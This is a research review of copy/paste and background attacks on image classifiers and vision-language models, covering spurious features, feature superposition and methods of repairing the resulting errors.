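As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of SNAFUE itself on a vision transformer or a multimodal model, though three later studies come close. There is no obvious technical obstacle, since the method needs an embedding and access to the weights, and both are available for many newer models.

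The nearest is by Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*. They searched large collections of captioned web pictures for logos, symbols and pieces of text that change a model's answer. They needed no synthetic patches. CLIP picked out pictures that matched phrases such as "a photo of a graphic", and they kept the top 1%. They then pasted each graphic at random locations into pictures from other classes and ranked it by how often the model reported the target:

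score = (pasted pictures labelled as the target) / (all pasted pictures)

Ten photographs per class were enough to find the most effective graphics. Of the positions tried in the last step, the top of the picture worked best, especially the middle of the top edge.

The attacks worked on several CLIP-type vision transformers and on LLaVA, a language model that takes pictures as input. Graphics found with one model kept up to 90% of their effectiveness on another. Some graphics contained no writing. Brown logos and animal symbols pushed the label towards "brown hair", and red and white designs pushed it towards "Japan". Combining symbols with words produced the highest success rates, close to 100%.

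This is the same basic procedure as SNAFUE's last step, applied to many more candidates, and it shows that such a search can succeed on newer kinds of models. But logos are unusual pictures, made to be recognized at a small size. The tasks were also easier to attack than ImageNet. Some had very few possible answers, such as "smiling" or "frowning", whereas a targeted attack on ImageNet must reach one class out of 1,000. A score without subtraction would also count pictures the model had already labelled as the target before the paste. Qraitem and colleagues did design their final evaluation to exclude cases where the graphic merely hides an important part of the picture.

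Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search for edits instead of objects to paste. A multimodal language model describes a change of background, weather or surface material, an image editor makes it, and the language model uses the classifier's confidences to propose the next change. With at most 100 queries per picture, this fooled a ResNet-50 on 94% of pictures and two vision transformers, Swin and DeiT, on 89% and 88%. These figures are not comparable with SNAFUE's, because any wrong label counted as a success and the search ran separately for each picture.

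Their test of reused instructions is more similar to a class-universal attack. They applied each instruction that had worked on one picture, unchanged, to 50 other photographs of the same class. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, mislabeled 34.6% of the photographs edited with instructions found by attacking it. This figure seems to include photographs that ConvNeXt would have got wrong without any edit, which SNAFUE's definition of success would subtract. Instructions from a version without the guided search gave 25.7%, so the search added about nine percentage points. The rest came from ordinary errors and the effects of editing in general.

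Neither study pastes photographs of everyday objects. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, come closer to this, but chose their objects by design and not by search. They added one to four objects to photographs from ImageNet-9, a set with nine broad classes, and asked four multimodal models that reason in words before answering to name the main object. The added objects fell into three groups:

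- objects that go with the class in the photograph, such as a bird cage in a picture of a bird;
- objects that go with a different class, such as a bird cage in a picture of a vehicle;
- objects that go with none of the classes in particular, such as a television.

Objects associated with a different class lowered accuracy most, while those associated with the right class did little or no harm. Accuracy also fell further when the objects were larger or more numerous. The sort of content that a copy/paste attack adds can therefore mislead current multimodal models, even when the original object stays in full view. The added objects made the task harder but didn't make the models reason for longer.

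When Bae and colleagues pasted the new objects in directly, the models' reasoning sometimes mentioned that the picture might be a composite. To avoid this, they used an image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to draw the objects into the scene, and people checked that the main object had not changed. SNAFUE pastes in squares with hard edges, but older classifiers such as ResNet-18 have no way to report that a square looks added. A multimodal model might recognize the square as an addition and discount it, so the same search could find fewer errors even if the model's underlying associations were just as strong.

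## Errors learned from the training images

In two of the attacks that SNAFUE found, pasting a cat into images of envelopes made a ResNet-18 label them "carton", and pasting a child into images of tandem bicycles made it label them "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute both errors to biases in ImageNet. This is plausible because cats like sitting in boxes, people often photograph them there, and most tricycle riders are small children. If the training photographs follow the same pattern, a cat is evidence for "carton", and training rewards a network for using that evidence.

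This explanation is inferred from the network's errors. Counting the cats in the training photographs of cartons and in those of envelopes would test it directly. Casper and colleagues attribute some of their other attacks to the way the network represents images, which better photographs might not change. Choosing the right repair therefore depends on knowing which fault caused the error.

### When a feature counts as spurious

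A spurious feature appears alongside a class in the training data but doesn't make something a member of that class. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) defines this more exactly, using the set C of all pictures that contain an object of the class and the set S of all pictures that contain the feature.

- The feature is correlated with the class if it often appears with the object but also appears without it, so that S lies partly inside C and partly outside.
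- A correlated feature is spurious if the classifier uses it as evidence for the class.
- A spurious feature is harmful if it is enough on its own to make the classifier choose the class when the object is absent.

Bird feeders are one example. About 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Several classifiers label photographs of feeders "hummingbird" even when there is no hummingbird in them. Some of these photographs show bees on the feeder, and "bee" is an ImageNet class, but the feeder affects the label more than the bees do. This is much the same error as in a copy/paste attack, except that nobody has edited the photograph.

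The definition by sets does not quite separate spurious features from parts of the object. Wheels often appear without tricycles, yet they are part of a tricycle. One also has to ask whether the feature belongs to the object, as an air tank belongs to a scuba diver's equipment and noodles do not belong to a wok, however often they are in one.

It is reasonable for a classifier to use context. Suppose that water appears in 90% of photographs of ships and in 10% of other photographs. Water in a photograph then multiplies the odds of a ship by 9. In a softmax, raising one logit by x multiplies the odds of that class by exp(x), so a classifier that has learned this correctly adds ln 9 ≈ 2.2 to the logit for "ship" when water is present. If it added 6 instead, the odds would rise by a factor of about 400, and the classifier might label an empty sea "ship".

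Pasting can cause errors even when a network weights context correctly. A cat is evidence for a carton only if cats appear with cartons more often than with envelopes. If an experimenter pastes a cat into every photograph, its presence carries no information, but the network still adds 2.2 in favor of "carton", and the label changes wherever "envelope" was ahead by less than that. A successful attack between two similar classes therefore proves that context can override an object that is still in view, but not that the network overrates context in ordinary photographs.

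### Whether other networks make the same error

Networks trained on the same photographs should tend to share errors that come from those photographs, but mostly not errors that arose by accident in one network. Mu and Andreas compared their ResNet-18 with an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161, all trained on Places365. In the ResNet-18, a unit that responded to water that isn't blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole". When they turned the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, many of the networks switched to "grotto". Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, which had led to the prediction "clean room", had no such general effect. Mu and Andreas took the swimming hole error as a sign of a bias in the training data and the igloo error as a quirk of one model.

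Both inferences are reasonable, but either could be wrong. The igloo may have failed to change the label in the other networks only because the label is a coarse measure. If the gap between "corridor" and "clean room" was 2 in every network, and the igloo shifted it by 2.5 in the ResNet-18 and by 1.5 in the others, every network would have the association but only the ResNet-18 would make the error. Comparing confidences over many corridors would show whether this happened. A network can also miss a correlation that is in the data, so a fault that appears in only one network may still come from the photographs.

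Agreement among the four networks can also mislead. All are convolutional and learned from the same kind of labels, so they may share a tendency that would appear even if they had been trained on other photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks generally favoured texture over shape, while people relied on shape. When the researchers gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

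Such an error would pass the cross-network test, but its cause could be either the data or the architecture. Geirhos and Michaelis therefore trained the same architecture on a stylized version of ImageNet, and it learned to rely on shape. This showed that the architecture alone hadn't forced the preference for texture. Retraining on altered images takes more work than trying an attack on three more networks, but it gives much better evidence about the cause.

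### Surveys of ImageNet

Singla and Feizi (2021) also searched all of ImageNet for spurious features and produced *Salient ImageNet*, a dataset that marks which visual features belong to the object and which are spurious. Neuhaus and colleagues report that Singla and Feizi examined the five units that contributed most to each class on average, had five people judge them, and found 630 spurious features in 357 classes.

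Neuhaus and colleagues looked at combinations of units instead. For the training photographs of one class, they used principal component analysis to find the combinations of the logit's terms, w(c,k) × a(k), that vary most from photograph to photograph, which gives

logit(c) = constant + α(1) + α(2) + …

where each α is the contribution of one combination. For "hummingbird", one of them was high when a feeder was present. For ten combinations per class, a person looked at the five training photographs that scored highest and at a picture optimized from plain grey to raise α. They used an adversarially trained network, since an ordinary one would have produced noise. Labelling all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours and gave 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The count is lower than Singla and Feizi's partly because the criteria were stricter: the optimized picture had to show mainly the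 spurious feature.

They then chose 100 of these features and, for each, collected 75 real photographs that showed the feature but not the class. They scored a classifier by how well its confidence in the class separated these photographs from photographs of the class. For hummingbirds and feeders, the score is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of a hummingbird gets a higher confidence for "hummingbird" than a randomly chosen photograph of a feeder. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

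| Network | Trained on ImageNet only | First trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 0.850 | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. The same architecture made fewer of these errors after training on it, as one would expect if the training data caused them, though the extra photographs may have helped in other ways too. The test may also be unfair to networks resembling the four classifiers used to select its photographs, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only those that at least two of the four had misclassified. More data did not eliminate the errors. A CLIP-based transformer first trained on about two billion captioned pictures scored 0.912, no better than the ViT-B, and even networks trained on ImageNet-21k still had difficulty with flagpoles and bookshops.

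### Experiments that move objects and backgrounds

Changing an object's surroundings while keeping the object the same shows how much the surroundings matter. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos did this in *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) with object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph along its outline, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it across in steps. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it reported a chair. It also made errors on other objects in the room, missing a cup and a book it had detected before and relabelling a chair as a couch.

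Researchers pasted an object at many positions in 29 pictures and compared the detector's boxes before and after. At 20.6% of positions, the average overlap between old and new boxes fell below one half. When they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the others, the figure was 4.5%. Most of the large effects therefore came from the pasted object covering other objects. The rest did not necessarily come from learned associations either. In another picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blanking out everything but the cat corrected the label, but then filling the area outside the cat's box with random noise changed it to "dog". No training photograph links noise with dogs, so surroundings can also interfere with recognition without suggesting which objects usually appear in them.

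Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (*Noise or Signal*, 2020) used backgrounds that networks do associate with objects. They built ImageNet-9, the set of nine broad classes that Bae and colleagues later used, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified ordinary pictures correctly about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

They then compared accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds from any class, a comparison Moayeri and colleagues later used. Both sets contain traces of pasting, so the effects of those traces cancel out. The difference in accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on the nine classes. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict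 the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of all non-insect objects as insects. That would be a high success rate for a copy/paste attack, though a background takes up far more of the picture than a patch and there were only nine classes.

More accurate networks depended less on backgrounds, so one might expect the effect to have faded since 2020. It has not disappeared. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP, on objects pasted into 1,137 backgrounds from which software had removed the original object. They measured how far apart two classes are by comparing the lists of weights that lead to them in the last layer:

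distance(i, j) = 1 − cosine similarity of w(i) and w(j)

and averaged this over ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale. As the distance between the pasted object and the background's original class grew, accuracy fell for all 35 models. Between the nearest and the most distant pairs, the drop was about 9 to 19 percentage points. Backgrounds with no object in them still let six representative models name the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, when guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

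This is compatible with SNAFUE's finding that attacks worked far better between similar classes, because the two experiments measure different things. A SNAFUE attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one particular wrong label, which is easier to achieve if that label's score was already close to the correct label's. Bersch and colleagues count correct labels, and a related background adds evidence for the correct one. Their result also depends on how distance is measured. The steady decline did not appear with distances from the WordNet hierarchy, for example. For some backgrounds, accuracy rose as the distance grew. These were more often rooms and other human surroundings than natural scenes.

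In some of the pictures that one vision transformer misclassified, the final activations at many patches still indicated the right object, but the class token, from which the network takes its answer, did not. A simple rule that re-ranked the answers using the patch activations recovered up to 5.7 percentage points of accuracy on the pictures used to develop it. So some of these errors may occur because the network fails to combine evidence it already has.

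Not every classifier relies on the background. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) tested a program that detects seals in wildlife images. When the seal was replaced with realistic ice, the program detected nothing in 36 of 44 images, so the ice alone was seldom enough to trigger a detection. The ice could still contribute when a seal is present, and pasting the same seals onto grass or sand would test this.

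### Multimodal models

Multimodal language models learn from far more varied images than ImageNet's, paired with text instead of labels from a fixed list. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious features that mislead these models, starting from GPT-4o's wrong answers to 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out the errors that seemed to come from a spurious feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene.

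For each remaining question, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 features. They then tested 15 models.

| Model | Original questions | New pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
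| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-4o's score of 15.3% means little, because the original questions were ones it had already failed. The other models' scores are more informative, because they all did worse than guessing on the same questions and so must often have picked the same wrong answers as GPT-4o. This is in effect a cross-network test among models from several companies. Their training data presumably overlap but are not identical, so the shared errors suggest patterns in web images generally more than quirks of one dataset.

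The comparison with ordinary questions probably exaggerates the effect, since those are different questions and may be easier. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Warning GPT-4o about spurious features raised its accuracy on the new pictures from 42.9% to 58.1% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about two points.

### Repairing the data

If a network has learned to associate cats with cartons, the obvious remedy is to train it on more images of cats with envelopes. Much of the research on this uses Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting land birds and water birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training set, most backgrounds match the bird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it gets wrong most often. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, poses a similar problem because the task is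 to recognise blond hair and few of the men are blond.

Rebalancing the training images or making new ones can reduce these errors. Group DRO trains a network to do as well as possible on the group where it performs worst, which requires labeling the groups first. JTT (Just Train Twice) doesn't need these labels. It trains a network, finds the images that network gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training.

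Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, use a method called SCGS to make new training pictures. It takes a misclassified training picture, finds the region that led to the wrong label, and uses an image generator to draw the right class around that region. For example, if the network labelled a dog as a cat because of the bed in the picture, SCGS adds more pictures of dogs on beds to the training set.

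| Method | Waterbirds: average / worst group | CelebA: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.1% / 68.8% | 94.6% / 45.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.8% / 90.6% | 92.9% / 86.3% |
| JTT | 89.9% / 86.4% | 88.1% / 81.5% |
| SCGS | 90.6% / 77.9% | 91.5% / 69.6% |
| JTT and SCGS | 90.9% / 88.3% | 89.8% / 82.5% |

Rebalancing improved accuracy on the worst group more than generated pictures did, and every method lowered average accuracy on CelebA. On MetaShift, a small set of 1,664 cat and dog images, SCGS did better, with 75.3% accuracy on the worst group compared with 66.0% for Group DRO. Generated pictures may be most useful when the original data contain too few counterexamples to reweight.

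*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on perturbed, wrongly labelled pictures, but uses changes that are plausible for the new label. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 64.97% with ordinary training to 76.05% and lowered overall accuracy from 87.56% to 86.54%.

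Pasting objects onto random backgrounds during training is simpler. When Xiao and colleagues did this, accuracy rose by 17.3 percentage points on randomly mixed pictures and by 22.3 points on pictures whose background always came from one particular wrong class. The network could no longer classify backgrounds alone much better than by guessing (15% accuracy against 11%). But it was less accurate than before on ordinary pictures, where the background is usually a good clue.

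The loss of accuracy on ordinary questions can be larger in multimodal models. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their generated pictures for some spurious features and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on the original questions but fell from 81.2% to 67.2% on ordinary ones. The most obvious answer to every training question was likely to be wrong, so the model may have partly learned to avoid obvious answers. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data made both changes smaller, with accuracy reaching 64.8% on the original questions and falling to 74.5% on ordinary ones.

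### Repairing the network

It is also possible to leave the training data alone and remove a spurious feature's influence from the finished network. Neuhaus and colleagues do this with SpuFix, which subtracts the positive contributions of the combinations they had marked as spurious:

new logit(c) = logit(c) − sum of max(α(l), 0) over the spurious combinations l

Suppose a feeder adds 3 to the logit for "hummingbird", and SpuFix subtracts that 3. For a picture of bees on a feeder, "hummingbird" might score 4 and "bee" 3.5. The subtraction lowers "hummingbird" to 1, so the network answers "bee". A real hummingbird at a feeder might drop from 10 to 7 and keep its label. In the adversarially trained network, SpuFix raised the separation score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the lost correct answers had relied on something other than the labeled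 object. In test pictures of "puck", for instance, the puck is often out of the frame. Newer networks gained less, mostly under 0.03, and lost almost no accuracy.

Hernandez and colleagues tried deleting whole units. They first trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 pictures for each of ten classes, printing the correct class name in the corner of half the pictures so that the network would learn a spurious feature. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test pictures with a random class name printed on them, compared with 69.9% on pictures without printed names.

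Hernandez and colleagues examined 1,024 units, and MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of them. Deleting 13 of these 300 units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the drop caused by the printed names. Deleting units in the same way but ignoring their descriptions raised accuracy by less than one point, so the descriptions did help identify which units to delete. However, the researchers used the misleading test pictures to decide how many units to delete. When they didn't use those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points, which is closer to what to expect in practice. They first deleted the units that mattered least for ordinary accuracy, which should limit the loss of accuracy on other images.

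### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

These repairs deal with features that somebody has already identified, and a picture usually contains several such features. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that training a network to ignore one shortcut can make it rely more on others. One of their test sets, UrbanCars, consists of composites, like Waterbirds. Each picture combines a car, a background and a second object that tends to go with them, according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026). The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the background matches the car in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures.

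A linear score with invented weights shows how the effect arises. The car, background and object each count as +1 if they fit the true class and −1 if they don't, and a positive weighted total gives the right label. Before the repair, their weights are 2, 2 and 1. The repair removes the background, and training compensates by changing the weights to 2.5, 0 and 3.

| Picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
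| Everything fits | 5 | 5.5 |
| Only the background is wrong | 1 | 5.5 |
| Only the object is wrong | 3 | −0.5 |
| Both are wrong | −1 | −0.5 |

The repair works for city cars on country roads but creates a new error for city cars next to a cow. The worst score still improves slightly, from −1 to −0.5. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves that this pattern holds generally in a simple linear model. As repairs cover more of the shortcuts, accuracy on the worst group never falls, although individual groups can get worse. Experiments with deep networks showed signs of the same pattern. Alavi also warns about edits that mistakenly change a training picture's true class. In the model with noiseless data, accepting just one such type of edit can make the classifier ignore the object itself.

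The *Whac-A-Mole* study proposes Last Layer Ensemble, a method for reducing several shortcuts at once. To repair errors found through copy/paste attacks, Casper and colleagues suggest training the classifier on the pictures that SNAFUE finds. Pasting the same cats onto envelopes after this repair would show only whether that one error was gone. Finding any other cue that had grown stronger during retraining would require running the whole search again.

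## Errors from unrelated things that share a detector

Cats probably lead a ResNet-18 to answer "carton" because people photograph cats in boxes. Pasting a baseball into a picture of a grey whale must have changed the answer to "great white shark" for a different reason, because few photographs can show a shark with a baseball. In this case the network seems to use one internal detector for two unrelated things, so each counts as evidence for the other even if no training photograph contains both.

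*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* calls these detectors multi-use features, which respond to very different concepts that look similar. Its two examples are a detector for both a baseball's stitching and a shark's mouth, and another for both air tanks and steam locomotives. The first also appears close to the output of InceptionV1, where it supports "great white shark" as well as all sorts of balls, and "baseball" most of all.

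SNAFUE's automatic search found more errors that look like this. Black and white birds produced the label "killer whale", parallel lines produced "spatula", and red or orange cars produced "fiddler crab". Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to the network's representations, which presumably encode the two kinds of content as equivalent. They inferred this from the errors and did not trace any error to a particular unit.

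### Similar looks and unrelated content

In these examples, a single phrase can describe both kinds of content. "Black and white patches" is a fair summary of a detector that responds to both a magpie and a killer whale. The detector is just less specific than the class that relies on it. If the phrase is accurate, pasting in piano keys or a chessboard might work as well as pasting in a bird. An experimenter could check the phrase by separating the look from the object. If the baseball's stitching causes the error, red stitching on a white shoe should push the label towards "great white shark", and a plain white ball should not.

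Other detectors respond to things with nothing visible in common, which can only be described by listing them. A unit that responds to two or more unrelated kinds of content is called polysemantic. Mu and Andreas estimated how common such units are by inspecting 128 randomly chosen units from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of their ResNet-18, along with each unit's formula of up to ten concepts.

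| What the unit responds to | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related things that look alike | 50 | kinds of tower |
| Things with unrelated names that look alike | 28 | cradles, buses and fire escapes, which have vertical rails |
| A narrower version of one concept | 10 | water that isn't blue |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | bookcases and fire stations |

They counted the first 88 units, or 69%, as meaningful combinations and the other 40, or 31%, as polysemantic. If those judgements are right, the polysemantic share of all 512 units is probably between 24% and 38%, given the sample size. The multi-use features of the activation atlas correspond to the 28 units in the second row, so they are counted here as meaningful.

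The judgements could be wrong in two ways. First, a person may overlook a shared appearance. The formula for the unit that responds to bookcases and fire stations also includes garage doors and video shops, and all of these can show rows of upright rectangles. Second, the search adds a concept to a formula whenever this improves the match even slightly. For one unit classed as polysemantic, "pool table" alone had an IoU of 0.106, and adding arcade machines and television cameras raised it only to 0.124. Such a unit may mainly detect pool tables and respond weakly to a few other things.

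### How two features can share the same units

Superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has units, can also explain why a network would put unrelated things together. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed proportion in which the units become active, and these directions overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add the condition that the network can still recover roughly how strongly each feature is present. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction:

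reading(j) = a(j) + sum over the other features i of a(i) × (v(j) · v(i))

Here a(j) is the true strength of feature j and v(j) is its direction, a vector of length 1. The sum is interference. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, which is impossible when there are more features than units.

A layer with two units might have to store three features: books along (1, 0), palm trees along (0, 1) and fire engines along (0.6, 0.8). The overlap between books and fire engines is then 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

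| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Books reading | Palm trees reading | Fire engines reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books at strength 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Palm trees at strength 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Fire engines at strength 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Palm trees and books, both at strength 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Both units are polysemantic. Unit 1 responds to books and fire engines, and unit 2 to palm trees and fire engines. When a picture shows only one of these three things, the correct class still scores highest, so training does little to separate the features. But if someone pastes a bookcase into a photograph of palm trees, both units respond and "fire engine" scores highest, although the picture contains no fire engine.

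The size of the paste matters here, as it did for the baseball. With palm trees at 5 and books at b, the reading for fire engines is 4 + 0.6b. This is higher than palm trees once b exceeds about 1.67 and higher than books until b reaches 10, so the network classifies the image as a fire engine when b is between those values.

A small perturbation exploits interference by shifting many features slightly, while a paste strongly activates the few features that the pasted object has. Real layers have hundreds of units, so most overlaps are much smaller than 0.6, and one object will seldom cause enough interference to change the label unless the two classes were already close. This fits the finding that SNAFUE had little success between clothing and traffic objects. Some overlap is still unavoidable. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from an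 embedding with 512 entries, so the classes' lists of weights can't all be at right angles.

### Which features end up overlapping

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task in which they knew every feature. When a network had as many hidden units as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When it had fewer units than classes, the stored classes overlapped and attacks worked. The perturbations an optimizer found closely matched the ones predicted from the overlaps.

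The training data influenced which features overlapped. Features that were often active together tended to end up in directions that interfered less, because interference does the most harm when both are active. This suggests that overlap does the least harm between features for things that never appear in the same photograph, such as baseballs and sharks. Spurious features, by contrast, are learned from things that often appear together.

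Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on small photographs and compared the weights for different classes. Classes that look alike, such as "cat" and "dog", had similar weights. In one attack that changed "truck" to "car", the perturbation also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps between the weights predicted. Such predictions were much better when the embedding had very few dimensions. For ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. All of these attacks were norm-bounded perturbations, so the experiments support the mechanism but don't show that it causes copy/paste errors.

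They also found that networks trained from different random starting points developed similar patterns of overlap, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. This weakens the cross-network test, in which an error that several networks share suggests an association in the training photographs. Several networks could share an error because they all overlapped the same two features, even if those features never appeared together in a photograph. In the artificial task, attacks designed for one network worked on another 5% of the time when the features were independent and 98% of the time when correlations fixed their arrangement.

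### Describing CLIP's units in words

Researchers who want to exploit shared detectors in a transformer first have to find out what each unit contributes to the output. Gandelsman and colleagues studied this in a 12-layer version of CLIP, where the obvious approaches gave little information. A unit's direct contribution is almost the same for every picture, and switching a unit off reveals little because other units store the same information and later layers compensate for the loss.

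They therefore measured what they call the second-order effect, which is the information that passes from a unit through the later attention heads and from there to the output. An attention head is a part of a transformer that copies information between positions, and the heads that matter here copy it from the patches of the picture to the class token. The effect of unit n on a picture is

effect(n) = sum over later heads and positions of (activation × attention) × fixed vector

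The activation is the unit's value at that position, the attention is the weight the head gives to the position, and the fixed vector depends only on the head and the unit. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all units in layer 9 with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the activations themselves, which lets later layers compensate, accuracy was 52.3%.

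Each unit had a large effect on fewer than 2% of pictures, and a single direction described the effect well:

effect(n) ≈ x × r(n) + b(n)

Only the strength, x, changes from picture to picture. The direction r(n) explained just 48% of the variation in the effects, but replacing every effect in a layer with this approximation hardly changed CLIP's accuracy.

CLIP places pictures and sentences in the same space, so r(n) can be written as a weighted sum of text embeddings. A search picked up to 128 items for each unit from a pool, such as the 30,000 most common English words. The leading words for one unit were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the pictures it affected most included boats and cars. With 128 items per unit, CLIP was almost as accurate as before. But a sum of 128 words can fit many directions, so some of the words may only improve the fit and have little to do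 with what the unit detects.

### Scenes that fool CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues used these words to make pictures of one class that CLIP would assign to another. For dogs that CLIP should take for deer, the procedure was as follows:

1. Subtract the text embedding of "dog" from that of "deer" to get the direction that separates the two labels.
2. Choose the 100 units in layers 8 to 10 whose directions are most closely aligned with it, whether they point towards "deer" or away from it.
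3. Score every word by multiplying its weight in each unit by that unit's alignment, and adding up the products. Keep the 25 words with the highest scores, leaving out synonyms of "deer".
4. Have a language model write descriptions of scenes that contain a dog and as many of these words as possible, but no deer.
5. Have an image generator draw ten pictures for each of ten descriptions.

For example, a unit with an alignment of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the score of a word that has a weight of 0.5 in that unit. Gandelsman and colleagues ran the procedure three times for each pair and removed by hand any pictures that contained the target class or lacked the source class. CLIP chose between only the two class names. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled it for each source of words.

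| Source → target | Random units | Units' indirect effects | Words closest to the separating direction | Units' second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The words from random units give a baseline for how often CLIP errs on crowded generated scenes. That baseline is about one in 100 pictures or less, so 22.7 is a large effect. The other pairs reached only 5 to 8, and some of those differences are uncertain. For birds and frogs, the standard deviation over the three runs was 4.5 for the second-order words and 2.9 for the words closest to the separating direction, so the advantage of 8.0 over 5.0 could be due to chance.

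Dogs and deer are also the pair for which ordinary context could help the attack most. The procedure removes synonyms of "deer" but not words for the surroundings in which people photograph deer, such as woodland. A dog in woodland might fool CLIP because of a learned association, even if no unit responds to unrelated things. Trucks and ships are a better test of shared detectors. For that pair, words from second-order effects produced some errors, while words from every other source produced none.

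These scenes are not copy/paste attacks, because a generated scene has no unedited version to compare it with and differs from other pictures of dogs in many ways at once. The generator may draw a dog that looks slightly like a deer, or leave out half the objects in the description. Gandelsman and colleagues mapped which areas of some pictures contributed to the wrong answer, and the added objects contributed most. Pasting photographs of the same objects into ordinary photographs of dogs would test their effect more directly and show which object is responsible.

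Their analysis also treats each unit separately. They note that a unit that pushes the output towards one class may not activate when another unit pushes it towards a different class, which could make some attacks fail.

### A fault can have both causes

Errors learned from the data are harder to separate from errors caused by shared detectors than the examples suggest. The top words for one of CLIP's units were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". CLIP's training captions could well have linked all four, since snow closes schools and Advent falls in winter in the northern hemisphere, so a unit that looks polysemantic may reflect associations in the data. The unit for yachts and cabriolets also matched descriptions of stretch limousines, pinstriped suits and celebrity endorsements, which all suggest wealth, but wealth does not explain why it also matched the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

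One could also object that every shared detector comes from the data. A network keeps stitching and teeth in one detector because doing so doesn't increase its error on any training photograph. If ImageNet had contained thousands of photographs of whales next to baseballs, training would probably have produced separate detectors. On this view, the error with the cat in the carton comes from an association in the photographs, and the error with the baseball comes from a lack of photographs that would train the network to tell stitching from teeth.

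This is a reasonable way to describe the difference, and it leads to tests:

- **Counting.** If the pasted content appears with the target class in the training photographs more often than with the source class, a learned association is plausible. If the two never appear together, it is not.
- **Retraining without the pair.** Removing every photograph that shows both should weaken a learned association. It should not weaken a shared detector, and might even strengthen it.
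- **Retraining with more units.** A wider layer has room to store features separately, so errors from superposition should become rarer while learned associations remain. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, robustness fell steadily as they added classes without adding units.

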